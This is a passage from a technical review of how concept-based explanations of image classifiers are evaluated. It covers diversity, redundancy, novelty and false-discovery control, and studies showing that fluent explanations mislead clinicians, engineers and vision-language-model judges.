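| The same, plus reconstruction of the prediction | 4.04 | 0.63 | 90.5 |
| The same, with the classifier trained jointly | 1.92 | 0.67 | 91.2 |

The adversarial version evidently reused a few stock sentences. Adding feature reconstruction produced sentences with the most varied meanings, but CheXagent then recovered the prediction less often. Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest this was because the sentences had become less like the text CheXagent was trained on. Some of the extra variety may also have been irrelevant to the diagnosis.

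In the last two rows, joint training lowered Self-BLEU but raised the similarity of meaning, so the system used more varied words to write more similar explanations. Small differences in Self-BLEU are also unreliable here, because its standard deviation across three training runs with different random seeds was 1.55, more than the gap between 2.67 and 4.04.

Rio-Torto and colleagues say that explanations of similar images with the same disease should be similar but not identical, since identical ones might reflect biases in the dataset. This rules out a similarity of 1.0 but leaves the desirable range open. A useful baseline would be the similarity between explanations of dissimilar X-rays with the same predicted diagnosis. If neighbouring X-rays scored 0.63 and dissimilar ones 0.62, the explanations would hardly depend on the image, whereas a score of 0.40 for dissimilar ones would mean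 they follow the image fairly well.

Peirone and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for 610 pairs of videos, which people had rated for similarity in action, subjects, objects, location and order of events. They correlated these ratings with the similarity of GRACE's concept weights for the two videos. The average rank correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE, an earlier method that fits each input separately. For a classifier, the evaluator should judge the similarity of images by the classifier's features rather than by human ratings, because two photographs that look alike to people may get different labels, and their explanations should then differ.

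### Redundancy in wording and in effect

The de-duplication filters that many systems use during generation compare only words and their vectors. Whether the merged phrases are redundant depends on what the list is for. Peirone and colleagues compared a vocabulary of 2,139 terms with one of 700, in which one term, "clean", replaced "brush", "dust", "mop", "scrub" and similar verbs. The smaller vocabulary lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.56 to 0.51, but accuracy in finding the right video for a text query fell by less than one percentage point.

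Two phrases can also have nothing in common in their wording and still do the same work in the classifier. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a system that looks for such pairs. A language model proposes concepts for a bottleneck model based on CLIP, and the system then checks how each concept behaves:

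1. It scores every concept for each combination of validation image and label. The text given to CLIP contains both the label and the concept, so "long tail" can have different scores for "cat" and "hamster".
2. For each image, it divides the positive scores by the largest positive one and the negative scores by the size of the most negative one, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1.
3. It averages these scores over the images, which gives one number per label.
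4. It marks a label as active for the concept if the average exceeds 0.1.
5. If two concepts have the same active labels, it adds up the differences between their averages over those labels. If the total is below 0.3, it removes the concept with the smaller overall contribution.

It also removes any concept with no active label. If a label has no active concepts, or exactly the same active concepts as another label, the language model proposes more concepts. On CIFAR-10, this process ended after four rounds with nine concepts.

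In this invented example, the numbers are the averages from step 3:

| Concept | Zebra | Lion | Horse | Polar bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall grass | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.60 |
| Acacia trees | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.65 |
| Striped coat | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.30 |

A text filter would keep both "tall grass" and "acacia trees" because they name different things. But both are active only for zebra and lion, and their averages differ by 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so the system would remove "acacia trees". It would keep "striped coat" because that concept is active only for zebra.

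The feedback seems to improve the list as a whole. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 74.6%, and a score based on a language model's judgment of the concepts rose from 67.9 to 79.3. The system also adds missing concepts, so these gains can't be attributed to removing redundant ones.

The rule ignores inactive labels, so it would treat two concepts as the same even if only one counted strongly against "polar bear". Because the limit of 0.3 applies to a sum, a concept that is active for 30 labels would count as redundant only if another concept came within 0.01 of it per label, on average. The averages can also hide which images a concept applies to. If half the savanna photographs showed only grass and the other half only trees, the two concepts could have the same averages, and removing one would leave half the photographs unexplained. Correlating the two concepts' scores across images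 would reveal the difference.

Jiang and colleagues measure contributions inside a model they train themselves. For an existing classifier, the evaluator can use the change in the logits when a concept is removed. Two concepts with equal effects aren't necessarily redundant, so it is also worth removing both at once. Let E(A) be the fall in the class logit after removing concept A, and E(A, B) the fall after removing both:

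overlap = E(A) + E(B) − E(A, B)

| Relation between grass and trees | Remove grass | Remove trees | Remove both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They supply the same evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each contributes separately | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, one phrase can be dropped. In the second, the two phrases have equal effects that add up, so dropping one would hide half of the evidence. The third row shows duplicate cues, which single deletions fail to detect. The reader needs to know about both phrases in this case, ideally as "grass or trees".

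Repetition can even be useful if the phrases are used to find images rather than inform a reader. When Xiang and colleagues applied their generator to photographs of skin lesions, it produced "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture". All three appear to describe the coloured patches in many pictures of benign lesions. The researchers combined the ten concept clusters most closely associated with the patches and found the affected images with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. A report for a reader could replace all three phrases with "coloured patch", but a search for "orange circular marker" alone would probably have missed many of the images with green patches.

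### How the scores can mislead

Adding irrelevant phrases is the easiest way to raise a diversity score, so the faithfulness tests come first. Suppose someone adds "chandelier", "trumpet" and "snow" to the three zebra phrases in the earlier example, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to every other phrase. The mean similarity falls from 0.37 to 0.15 and the Vendi score rises from 2.15 to 5.00, although the list explains nothing more about the classifier.

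The same problem can arise during training. When Xiang and colleagues rewarded descriptions only for not matching other photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, and they report that the model began to treat background noise as a real attribute. When they rewarded descriptions only for matching their own photographs, the descriptions became generic.

Diversity scores also depend on the embedding model. Suppose a different text encoder gives the original three phrases similarities of 0.96, 0.64 and 0.64. The order is unchanged, but the mean becomes 0.75 and the Vendi score falls from 2.15 to 1.64. De-duplication thresholds depend on the encoder too, and they vary between systems. S²COPE uses 0.65, RLPO uses 0.95 for its seed words, and Language-Anchored Decomposition uses 0.80. A pair with a similarity of 0.75 would count as one concept in S²COPE and as two in the other systems. The systems may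 not use the same version of CLIP, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable.

An encoder can also miss a distinction that affects the classification. One of GRACE's clusters includes "glass door", "window" and "old window", which a classifier of building styles might treat very differently. If two encoders disagree about which of two lists is more diverse, it is safer to report the result as unclear.

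Finally, the number of concepts affects most of these measures. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of phrases, so a list of 25 has an advantage over a list of ten. Self-BLEU tends to rise with more sentences, because each one is compared with more references. The unique share usually falls as the list grows, because the generator repeats concepts more often. Dividing by the number of phrases doesn't always correct for list length. If phrases were drawn at random from 120 clusters of equal size, 25 phrases would cover about 23 clusters and 100 would cover about 68. The ratio of clusters to phrases would drop from 0.91 to 0.68, even though both lists were drawn the same way.

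Concept lists can differ greatly in length. Jiang and colleagues note that, for the same 200 bird species, one earlier system used 10,000 concepts and another only 32. To compare such systems, the evaluator can take the same number of top-ranked phrases from each, use one encoder for both, and report the score of a random list of the same length alongside theirs.

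## Measuring novelty and combining it with faithfulness

An evaluator has to choose a reference before measuring novelty. Researchers have compared concepts with the class's own photographs, with an existing vocabulary, and with what people expect a classifier to use. These measures can disagree. For example, "weightlifting", which LINE found for one neuron, was new relative to the word list the search started from, but it is an ordinary word that most people would think of if they saw the right photographs.

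### Distance from the class's photographs

The simplest measure of novelty is one minus the average cosine similarity between the concept's images and photographs of the class. Taparia and colleagues report these similarities for RLPO and three methods that take concepts from the class photographs: CRAFT, Lens (which also factorises the network's activations) and EAC (which cuts out objects with a segmentation model). The table gives the range across each method's concepts.

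| Method | CLIP similarity | CLIP distance | ResNet-50 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC (one concept) | 0.76 | 7.21 | 0.67 |
| Lens | 0.69–0.77 | 7.17–8.45 | 0.42–0.50 |
| CRAFT | 0.72–0.76 | 7.37–8.25 | 0.44–0.57 |
| RLPO | 0.49–0.52 | 10.48–10.74 | 0.02–0.04 |

All ten concepts had a TCAV score of 1.0, so Taparia and colleagues conclude that RLPO finds concepts that affect the network just as strongly but look less like the class. Their table is titled "Novel concepts", but in the text they present the same numbers as evidence of diversity.

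The CLIP distances provide almost no information beyond the CLIP similarities. If two vectors both have length r and their cosine similarity is s, the distance between them is r√(2(1 − s)). With r = 10.5, similarities of 0.76 and 0.49 give distances of 7.3 and 10.6, very close to the reported values.

The paper and its appendix don't report what unrelated images would score, so 0.49 is hard to interpret. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide a rough baseline in *Mind the Gap*. They computed the CLIP similarity of every pair among 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The average was 0.47 and the minimum was 0.05, because CLIP places all images in a narrow cone of its vector space. RLPO's concepts therefore resemble the class photographs about as much as two random photographs resemble each other.

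The baseline also varies between experiments. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average of about 0.3 for COCO images, which falls to zero after subtracting the mean vector and rescaling. An evaluator should therefore measure the baseline with the same version of CLIP and report novelty relative to it:

relative novelty = (s_class − s_concept) / (s_class − s_unrelated)

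Here each term is an average similarity to photographs of the class: s_class is for other photographs of the class, s_concept is for the concept's images, and s_unrelated is for arbitrary images. The score is 0 when the concept's images are as similar to the class photographs as those photographs are to each other, and 1 when they are only as similar as arbitrary images are. If s_class were 0.80 and s_unrelated 0.47, a CRAFT concept at 0.72 would score 0.24 and an RLPO concept at 0.49 would score 0.94. At that distance, images of mud and images of a chandelier could get the same novelty score.

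The ResNet-50 similarities of 0.02 to 0.04 are puzzlingly low. For ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.56 between arbitrary COCO images and a minimum of 0.23. If the figures were comparable, RLPO's images would be much less similar to the class than any two of those COCO images are to each other. More likely, Taparia and colleagues used a different layer or centred the vectors, in which case the ResNet-50 column needs its own baseline.

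The comparison between methods also favours RLPO. EAC, Lens and CRAFT use pieces of class photographs as concepts, so high similarity to the class photographs is almost guaranteed. RLPO's images come from Stable Diffusion and may differ from photographs in style as well as content. Generating zebra pictures with Stable Diffusion and comparing them with the zebra photographs would show how much of the distance comes from style.

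### Distance from a vocabulary

The novelty of a phrase can be measured against a list of words. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that LINE's winning phrase was missing from its starting vocabulary a quarter of the time on average, and 44% of the time in one case. They counted new phrases only after LINE had scored every phrase by the neuron's response, so an irrelevant phrase couldn't raise the count just by being unusual.

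The starting vocabulary consisted only of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which are mostly objects and animals. Any activity, colour or material is new compared with such a list, so the share would probably be much lower with a general dictionary as the reference. An exact comparison of words also counts paraphrases as new. A stricter measure uses the closest entry in the vocabulary:

novelty of t = 1 − the highest value of t · u_j over all entries j

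where t and u_j are the text vectors of the phrase and of entry j, each scaled to length one. The highest value is better than the average because a phrase that paraphrases one entry may still differ from the other 999.

The starting vocabulary also affects what the search can find. LINE begins with the five class names that activate the neuron most and five random ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the search never found one feature connected with graduation clothing, and that none of the starting words was related to it. A low count of new phrases may therefore mean either that the vocabulary was already adequate or that the search failed.

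### Distance from what people expect

Taparia and colleagues also tested whether people recognise RLPO's concepts as reasons for the network's label. They showed each of 50 participants ten class images, each paired with one concept from RLPO and one from an earlier method. For each image, participants chose whether one, both or neither of the concepts could be a reason for the label.

Accuracy is the share of answers that selected the concept. The *Exploration Gap* is 1 minus accuracy, and the *odds* are p/(1 − p), where p is accuracy. The experts were computer science graduates who knew about explainability.

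| Group | Reported n | Gap, earlier methods | Gap, RLPO | Odds, earlier methods | Odds, RLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laymen | 260 | 6.54% | 91.54% | 14.29 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 240 | 10.45% | 65.45% | 8.57 | 0.53 |

Fifty people were asked ten questions each, so n must count answers, which means there were about 26 laymen and 24 experts. The experts' percentages fit 220 answers better than 240 (23/220 is 10.45% and 144/220 is 65.45%), so two experts' answers may be missing.

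Answers from the same person are also not independent. If each person gave ten answers with a correlation of 0.3 between them, 260 answers would carry about as much information as 70 independent ones (260/(1 + 9 × 0.3)). The difference between 6.54% and 91.54% is large enough to remain convincing despite this dependence, but the comparison between laymen and experts is less certain.

Taparia and colleagues attribute the experts' smaller gap to domain knowledge. The experts may also have been more willing to choose both concepts. Laymen selected the earlier methods' concept in 243 of their 260 answers and RLPO's in 22, so they selected both in at least five. Experts selected the earlier methods' concept in 197 of their 220 answers and RLPO's in 76, so they selected both in at least 53.

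The main difficulty is interpreting the gap, because people may reject a concept either because it is new to them or because it is wrong. Taparia and colleagues take the gap as evidence that RLPO finds concepts that people cannot think of, but by using the word "accuracy" they assume that RLPO's concept is a correct answer. A chandelier offered as a reason for "zebra" would probably have a gap close to 100%, the best possible novelty score. The survey did not include an irrelevant concept, which could have revealed this problem.

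An evaluator could add two kinds of control: irrelevant pictures from the same generator, and unusual cues planted in a classifier during training. If people rejected the irrelevant pictures as often as RLPO's concepts, the gap would provide no evidence about RLPO. The planted cues would show how often people reject a surprising reason that is true. Asking participants to list their own reasons before they see any concepts would also help, because recognising an idea in a picture is a different task from thinking of it.

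### Screening thousands of words

Another way to find unexpected concepts is to test nearly every common word. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, do this with vocabularies of up to 20,000 words. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), works as follows:

1. A CLIP-type model computes the similarity of every word to every image in a test collection.
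2. For each word k, a linear regression predicts these similarities from the network's activations. It chooses the weights w that minimise ‖Aw − y_k‖² + λ‖w‖², where A contains the activations, y_k the similarities, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Scaled to length one, w is the word's direction.
3. The word's score is the average rate at which the output changes along that direction.
4. The procedure repeats on resampled sets of images, and a t-test checks whether the word's average score differs from zero.

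Each extra word adds little running time because the slowest steps depend on the images. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added eight seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds. Janizek and colleagues studied OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images, and used the log-probability of a word such as "malignant" as the output. The same steps work for an image classifier with the class logit as the output.

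On photographs of skin lesions, two words that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae", a term for bleeding under the skin. Neither word was quite accurate, because the images that best matched the two directions showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. To test whether ink had this effect, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of skin without lesions and added four purple dots. As the word scores had predicted, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but on lighter skin only when it contained none.

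The ink example also shows why novelty needs to be measured again after a concept's name is corrected. "Tattoo" is a surprising reason for a cancer diagnosis, but earlier researchers had already documented that skin classifiers rely on ink markings. The new finding was that this reliance varied with the prompt and the patient's skin colour.

Not every surprising word leads to such a discovery. In a test that separated fish from golf balls, the 25 highest-ranked words for fish included "suriname", "syndicate" and "nunavut", and those for golf balls included "pantera" and "acura". Some of these words may be loosely connected to the pictures. Janizek and colleagues describe VCR as a way to generate hypotheses that people have to check.

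They also tested VCR on models they had trained to rely to varying degrees on simple features, such as colour or shape. The scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effect of each feature. VCR failed for both pairs of features about position in the image. For two other pairs, the expected words were not significant, so the researchers used the top-ranked words, such as "bars" for stripes. Choosing the names after seeing the results makes the correlation look better than it would in practice, because someone who tested only the word "striped" would have missed the feature.

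### How many false finds to expect

If none of 20,000 words has any effect, a test at the 5% level will still flag about 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 of them. If 40 words do have an effect and the test detects 32 of them, the other 19,960 will produce about 998 false positives, so about 97% of the flagged words will be wrong. The false positives are also likely to be the most surprising words on the list.

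Janizek and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. But their t-test treats the resampled sets as new data, which makes the p-values too small and the test less strict than the threshold suggests. Suppose a word's average score is twice its standard deviation across 25 resampled sets. That standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so the p-value should be about 0.05. The t-test divides the standard deviation by √25, which gives t = 10 and a p-value far below the corrected threshold. More resampling would lower the p-value further, even with no new photographs.

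The correction also makes control phrases impractical at this scale, because a word would have to outscore 399,999 controls to reach a p-value of 0.0000025. It is more realistic to screen the large vocabulary quickly, keep perhaps 25 words, and test those on new photographs, correcting for only 25 hypotheses.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested a two-stage design of this kind. They studied patterns in the behaviour of generative models, not image classifiers, but language models proposed the hypotheses, as they do for many concept banks. They measured the *false discovery rate* (FDR), which is the expected value of

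number of false finds / number of finds

with the ratio counted as zero if there are no finds. Without a correction, the FDR of existing methods was between 0.4 and 0.95.

Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them with new data. They converted each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is false. One formula is E = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. To keep the FDR at or below α among K hypotheses, the evaluator accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least K/(kα).

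With K = 25, α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, a single phrase needs an e-value of 250, or a p-value of 0.000004. If five phrases pass together, each needs an e-value of only 50, or a p-value of 0.0001. These thresholds are strict because the guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other. That guarantee suits concept lists, where "fish", "fishing" and "fishery" will nearly always pass or fail together. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, the procedure brought the FDR close to the target of 0.1, but it found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

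### Why averaging the two scores fails

Averaging faithfulness and novelty scores is a flawed way to find concepts that are both faithful and novel. The table below illustrates the problem with invented scores for "zebra", each between 0 and 1.

| Concept | Faithfulness | Novelty | Average | Rank if faithfulness must exceed 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of zebra hide | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 3 |
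| Black and white stripes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Muddy ground | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.510 | 1 |
| Chandelier | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | Rejected |

"Chandelier" has the highest average because irrelevant phrases get almost the maximum novelty score. Changing the weights can't put mud first, because mud beats the chandelier only if faithfulness has more than 52.4% of the weight, and beats stripes only if faithfulness has less than 51.2%. Multiplying the scores puts mud first, but still ranks the chandelier above the zebra hide.

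The better rule is to reject every concept whose faithfulness is below a threshold and rank the rest by novelty, so that a high novelty score can't compensate for a lack of influence on the classifier. This ranking ignores differences in faithfulness above the threshold, such as between 0.16 and 0.90, so the list should show each concept's faithfulness and novelty scores.

Ranking by novelty also brings false discoveries to the top. Suppose 30 words pass a test with an FDR of 10%, so about three are irrelevant. If those three are the most novel, the first three reasons a reader sees are false. The FDR applies to the whole list and gives no guarantee about its top. An evaluator who plans to report only the five most novel concepts should therefore retest those five on new photographs, preferably by editing the concept in or out.

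### Setting the threshold from controls

Taparia and colleagues set RLPO's threshold of 0.7 by hand, but a threshold based on control phrases is easier to defend. In the zebra example, the threshold of 0.15 could be the highest faithfulness among 19 control phrases.

The controls should be as novel as the concepts they check. If every control is a variant of "striped animal", the threshold will be too high, because some of those variants affect the zebra logit. Phrases from unrelated classes are more suitable controls.

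*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) uses the whole distribution of such reference scores to estimate the probability that a concept with a given score is a false discovery. This probability is high in the middle of the distribution and low in the tails. The method uses more information than a comparison with only the highest control score, which one phrase can raise by chance.

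Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, give every concept its own control. A *knockoff* is an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other concepts, generated without looking at the class labels. A linear model then predicts the class from the concepts and their knockoffs together. For concept j, W_j is the absolute weight of the concept minus that of its knockoff. The threshold is the smallest positive t for which

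(1 + number of concepts with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the permitted FDR. An irrelevant concept is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the losses estimate the number of false finds. Suppose that at t = 0.3, twelve concepts pass and one lies below −0.3. The ratio is 2/12, or 0.17, which is too high for q = 0.1. If ten pass at t = 0.4 and none lies below −0.4, the ratio is 0.10 and the evaluator accepts all ten. Because the numerator is at least 1, the method can never accept fewer than ten concepts at q = 0.1, so it returns nothing for a classifier with only four real cues.

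Xu and colleagues designed the method for models that predict the class from concepts. To explain an existing classifier, the evaluator would have to replace the class label with the classifier's logit. They also found that statistical control doesn't guarantee a short list of concepts. With standard ways of learning concepts, the method still selected more than 80% of them, because nearly every learned concept had some relation to the class. They therefore added a penalty that pushes small weights to zero during training.

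That option isn't available for a classifier already in use, so the evaluator also needs a minimum effect size. With enough photographs, even a phrase that changes the zebra logit by 0.01 will beat its controls. The evaluator could exclude such phrases by requiring, for example, that removing the concept lowers the logit by at least 0.5 more than a control edit does. The right minimum depends on how the explanation will be used, and the evaluator should set it before looking at which concepts are novel.

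## How fluent explanations mislead readers, and how to test for it

A phrase can be well written, true of the photograph and better than its controls, and still give readers a false idea of the classifier. They may then trust the classifier in cases where it fails. An evaluator therefore has to test what readers learn about the classifier from an explanation, because asking whether they like it won't reveal this problem.

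### Three ways a good phrase misinforms

A phrase can describe the image without describing the cause of the classifier's decision. Two earlier methods returned "birdseed" and "feeding on ground" for the brambling photograph, and both phrases are true of it. Someone who took them as the classifier's reasons would expect it to miss a brambling in a tree and to mislabel other finches as bramblings when they eat seeds. If the classifier responds to orange plumage, as FaithTrace's influence score suggests, both expectations are wrong. Yamauchi and colleagues give a similar example with a ring-necked snake, for which Text-To-Concept identified a human hand in the picture and FaithTrace returned "yellow contrast". Readers will probably question the hand, which has nothing to do with snakes, but they are less likely to question birdseed, because birds eat it.

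A concept can also have the wrong name. RLPO's "running" concept for zebras consists of images of trees, and its heat map marks the background. A reader who sees only the word would expect the classifier to do worse on zebras that stand still, and would have no reason to test it on zebras on a treeless plain. One of RLPO's labels for tigers is "blurry image", and its heat map also marks the background. An engineer who took this label literally might sharpen the training photographs, which would not remove a dependence on the background.

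Taparia and colleagues looked at the heat map. They fine-tuned GoogleNet on 100 generated tiger images, and the TCAV scores of two colour concepts then rose from 0.66 to 1.0. They concluded that the classifier now relies only on the tiger. But each concept has its own TCAV score, so a rise for colour doesn't show that the background matters less. Showing that would require a lower score for the "blurry image" concept, or a test with changed backgrounds.

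The third problem is omission. "Orange scales" may really influence the label "goldfish", but a reader who isn't told that the glass aquarium also influences it will be surprised when the classifier fails on a goldfish in a pond. Omissions also occur when a language model turns technical findings into readable text. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek list the ten neurons that most influence a prediction, with a short description of each and its position in the image. GPT-4 then turns the list into a paragraph.

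Annotators who compared the paragraphs with the lists found that 44% of the paragraphs left something out and 8% added something unsupported. Omissions were to be expected, because the prompt told GPT-4 to summarise and to put readability first. Both kinds of error were significantly more common with Llama 3 70B, but the annotators' overall quality ratings didn't fall. If people overlook such errors with the list in front of them, readers without it have little chance of noticing them.

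### Why outside judges miss these errors

Suppose two classifiers label the same photograph "goldfish", one because of the fish's colour and the other because of the tank. A judge who sees only the photograph, the label and the explanation "orange scales" has the same evidence in both cases, and so must give the explanation the same rating, although it is right for only one classifier. A more careful or better-informed judge would have the same problem, because the missing information is inside the classifier.

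RLPO's feedback comparison is a practical example. When eight students or GPT-4o rated the images in place of the TCAV score, they could tell whether the images suited the class but could not give explanations specific to the model. Taparia and colleagues present this as a yes-or-no result without reporting how often the ratings disagreed with the TCAV scores, but the goldfish argument still supports their conclusion.

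Researchers still use judges of this kind. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a language model rates concept-based explanations from 1 to 5. The model receives the image, the candidate labels, the predicted class, the explanation and a description of the explanation's format, but no measurements from inside the classifier. It can therefore assess clarity or agreement with the image, but not faithfulness.

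In *CAuSE*, the judge is also given the output of LIME, a method that estimates which words and image regions influenced the classifier, and uses it to rank three explanations. This lets the judge base its ranking on evidence about the classifier, but it will repeat any mistake that LIME makes. Image regions also can't show whether the classifier used the "snake body" or its "scaly texture".

### Vision-language models as judges

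A plausible explanation can also change a vision-language model's judgment, even when the image contains the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause errors. The models had to accept or reject a proposed answer to each question, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. The researchers varied only the text that accompanied the answer.

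| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

A plain justification was as misleading as a deliberately persuasive argument. The models accepted more of the correct answers as well as more of the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. That small drop understates how much the explanations misled them.

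Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept. Let R_w and R_c be the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_c)

c = [z(R_w) + z(R_c)] / 2

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the judge accepts more readily. On the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 but barely changes d′, from 0.54 to 0.61. The explanations made the models more willing to accept an answer without making them clearly better at checking it.

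The eight open-source models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points when they saw an explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose. On a separate set of images, however, Luna's rate fell too.

Of the two control texts, generic text with no relevant content made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, while an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to do so. A judge may therefore reject "chandelier" as a reason for "zebra" and still accept "birdseed" for the brambling. An evaluator who tests a judge only with irrelevant phrases will overestimate how well it judges.

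Changing the prompt gave limited protection. Compared with explanations alone, telling the models to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and making them answer the question first increased it by 13%. One model gained 22.7 points from the conservative instruction but another lost one point, so an evaluator would have to test the instruction on the model in use.

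This experiment tested whether the models could recognise wrong answers, not unfaithful explanations. Judging faithfulness is harder, because the image doesn't contain the answer.

### What the engineers' approval measures

Taparia and colleagues also ran a study with 19 machine learning engineers. They first showed the engineers RLPO's concepts for "zebra" and asked which ones mattered to GoogleNet, without saying that RLPO had selected all of them. Every engineer chose "stripes", some also chose "mud", and most missed "running".

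The researchers then showed the engineers where the concepts appeared in a photograph and asked for their opinion. Eighteen of the 19 engineers agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network better, and 16 agreed that it gave them new insights.

Taparia and colleagues conclude that the concepts help engineers discover patterns they had not imagined. The first half of the study shows that most engineers would not have picked "running" themselves, but the second half measures only approval. An engineer who wrongly decided that GoogleNet recognises the way zebras run would also report a new insight. The researchers did not ask the engineers to predict anything about the network, and no comparison group saw a false explanation. The 94.7% approval rate would mean very little if 18 of 19 engineers had also approved of "birdseed" as a reason for "brambling".

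Wojciechowski and colleagues compared how easy readers found explanations to understand with how well the explanations helped them pick neurons that affected the classifier's answer. People read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of descriptions, and the researchers then switched those neurons off. Readers rated ordinary image captions the easiest to understand, with an average of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the new method. But switching off the neurons they chose after reading a caption changed the classifier's answer in only 20% of cases, compared with 66% for the new method.

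The comparison gives the new method an advantage because its paragraphs were written from the same neuron descriptions that appeared in the list, so readers could partly succeed by matching words. In a second test, people covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image. This changed the classifier's answer in 88% of cases with the new method and in 50% with captions. This test doesn't depend on matching neuron descriptions, but the new method's paragraphs also name positions in the image, which makes it easier to decide what to cover.

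### Clinicians and a chest X-ray model

The most direct evidence on how readers use such text comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a saliency map (a heat map of influential regions), the diagnosis with a written explanation, and the diagnosis with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier made all the diagnoses. They selected the cases so that 70% of the diagnoses were correct.

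Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a sentence can describe an X-ray accurately without giving the classifier's reason. But they make the study relevant to the brambling problem, because some explanations were accurate about the image even though the diagnosis was wrong.

Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the diagnosis was wrong, participants with written explanations alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both text and map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with the map alone. If the text accompanying a wrong diagnosis was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than if they had no explanation.

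Participants had the opposite preferences, liking text best and saliency maps least. They also thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's preferences did not correlate with how well they could predict a model's behaviour.

How the text was generated may have contributed to the over-reliance. The generator learned from sentences in radiology reports and received the classifier's diagnosis as an input. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that such training produces explanations that reflect the human annotators' reasoning instead of the model's. They add that explaining errors this way would require people to write explanations for wrong predictions, and those predictions differ from model to model. A generator trained on reports will tend to justify a wrong diagnosis with the reasons a radiologist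 would give if it were correct.

Combining text with a saliency map helped when correct diagnoses came with good explanations and wrong diagnoses came with poor ones. In those cases, participants who saw both text and map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw text alone. A poor map seems to have helped them notice that the diagnosis was wrong.

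Marking the image can also make wrong answers more convincing. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. The box only repeated the claim in the text, while a saliency map is computed from the classifier and can conflict with the text. This may explain the difference between the two results, although one experiment tested models and the other tested people.

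### Other clinical studies

Some studies have found that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to detecting melanomas and to recognising harmless lesions. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

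The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations tend to do well on questionnaires but less well in rigorous tests of accuracy. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, the AI's predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation, 31% changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

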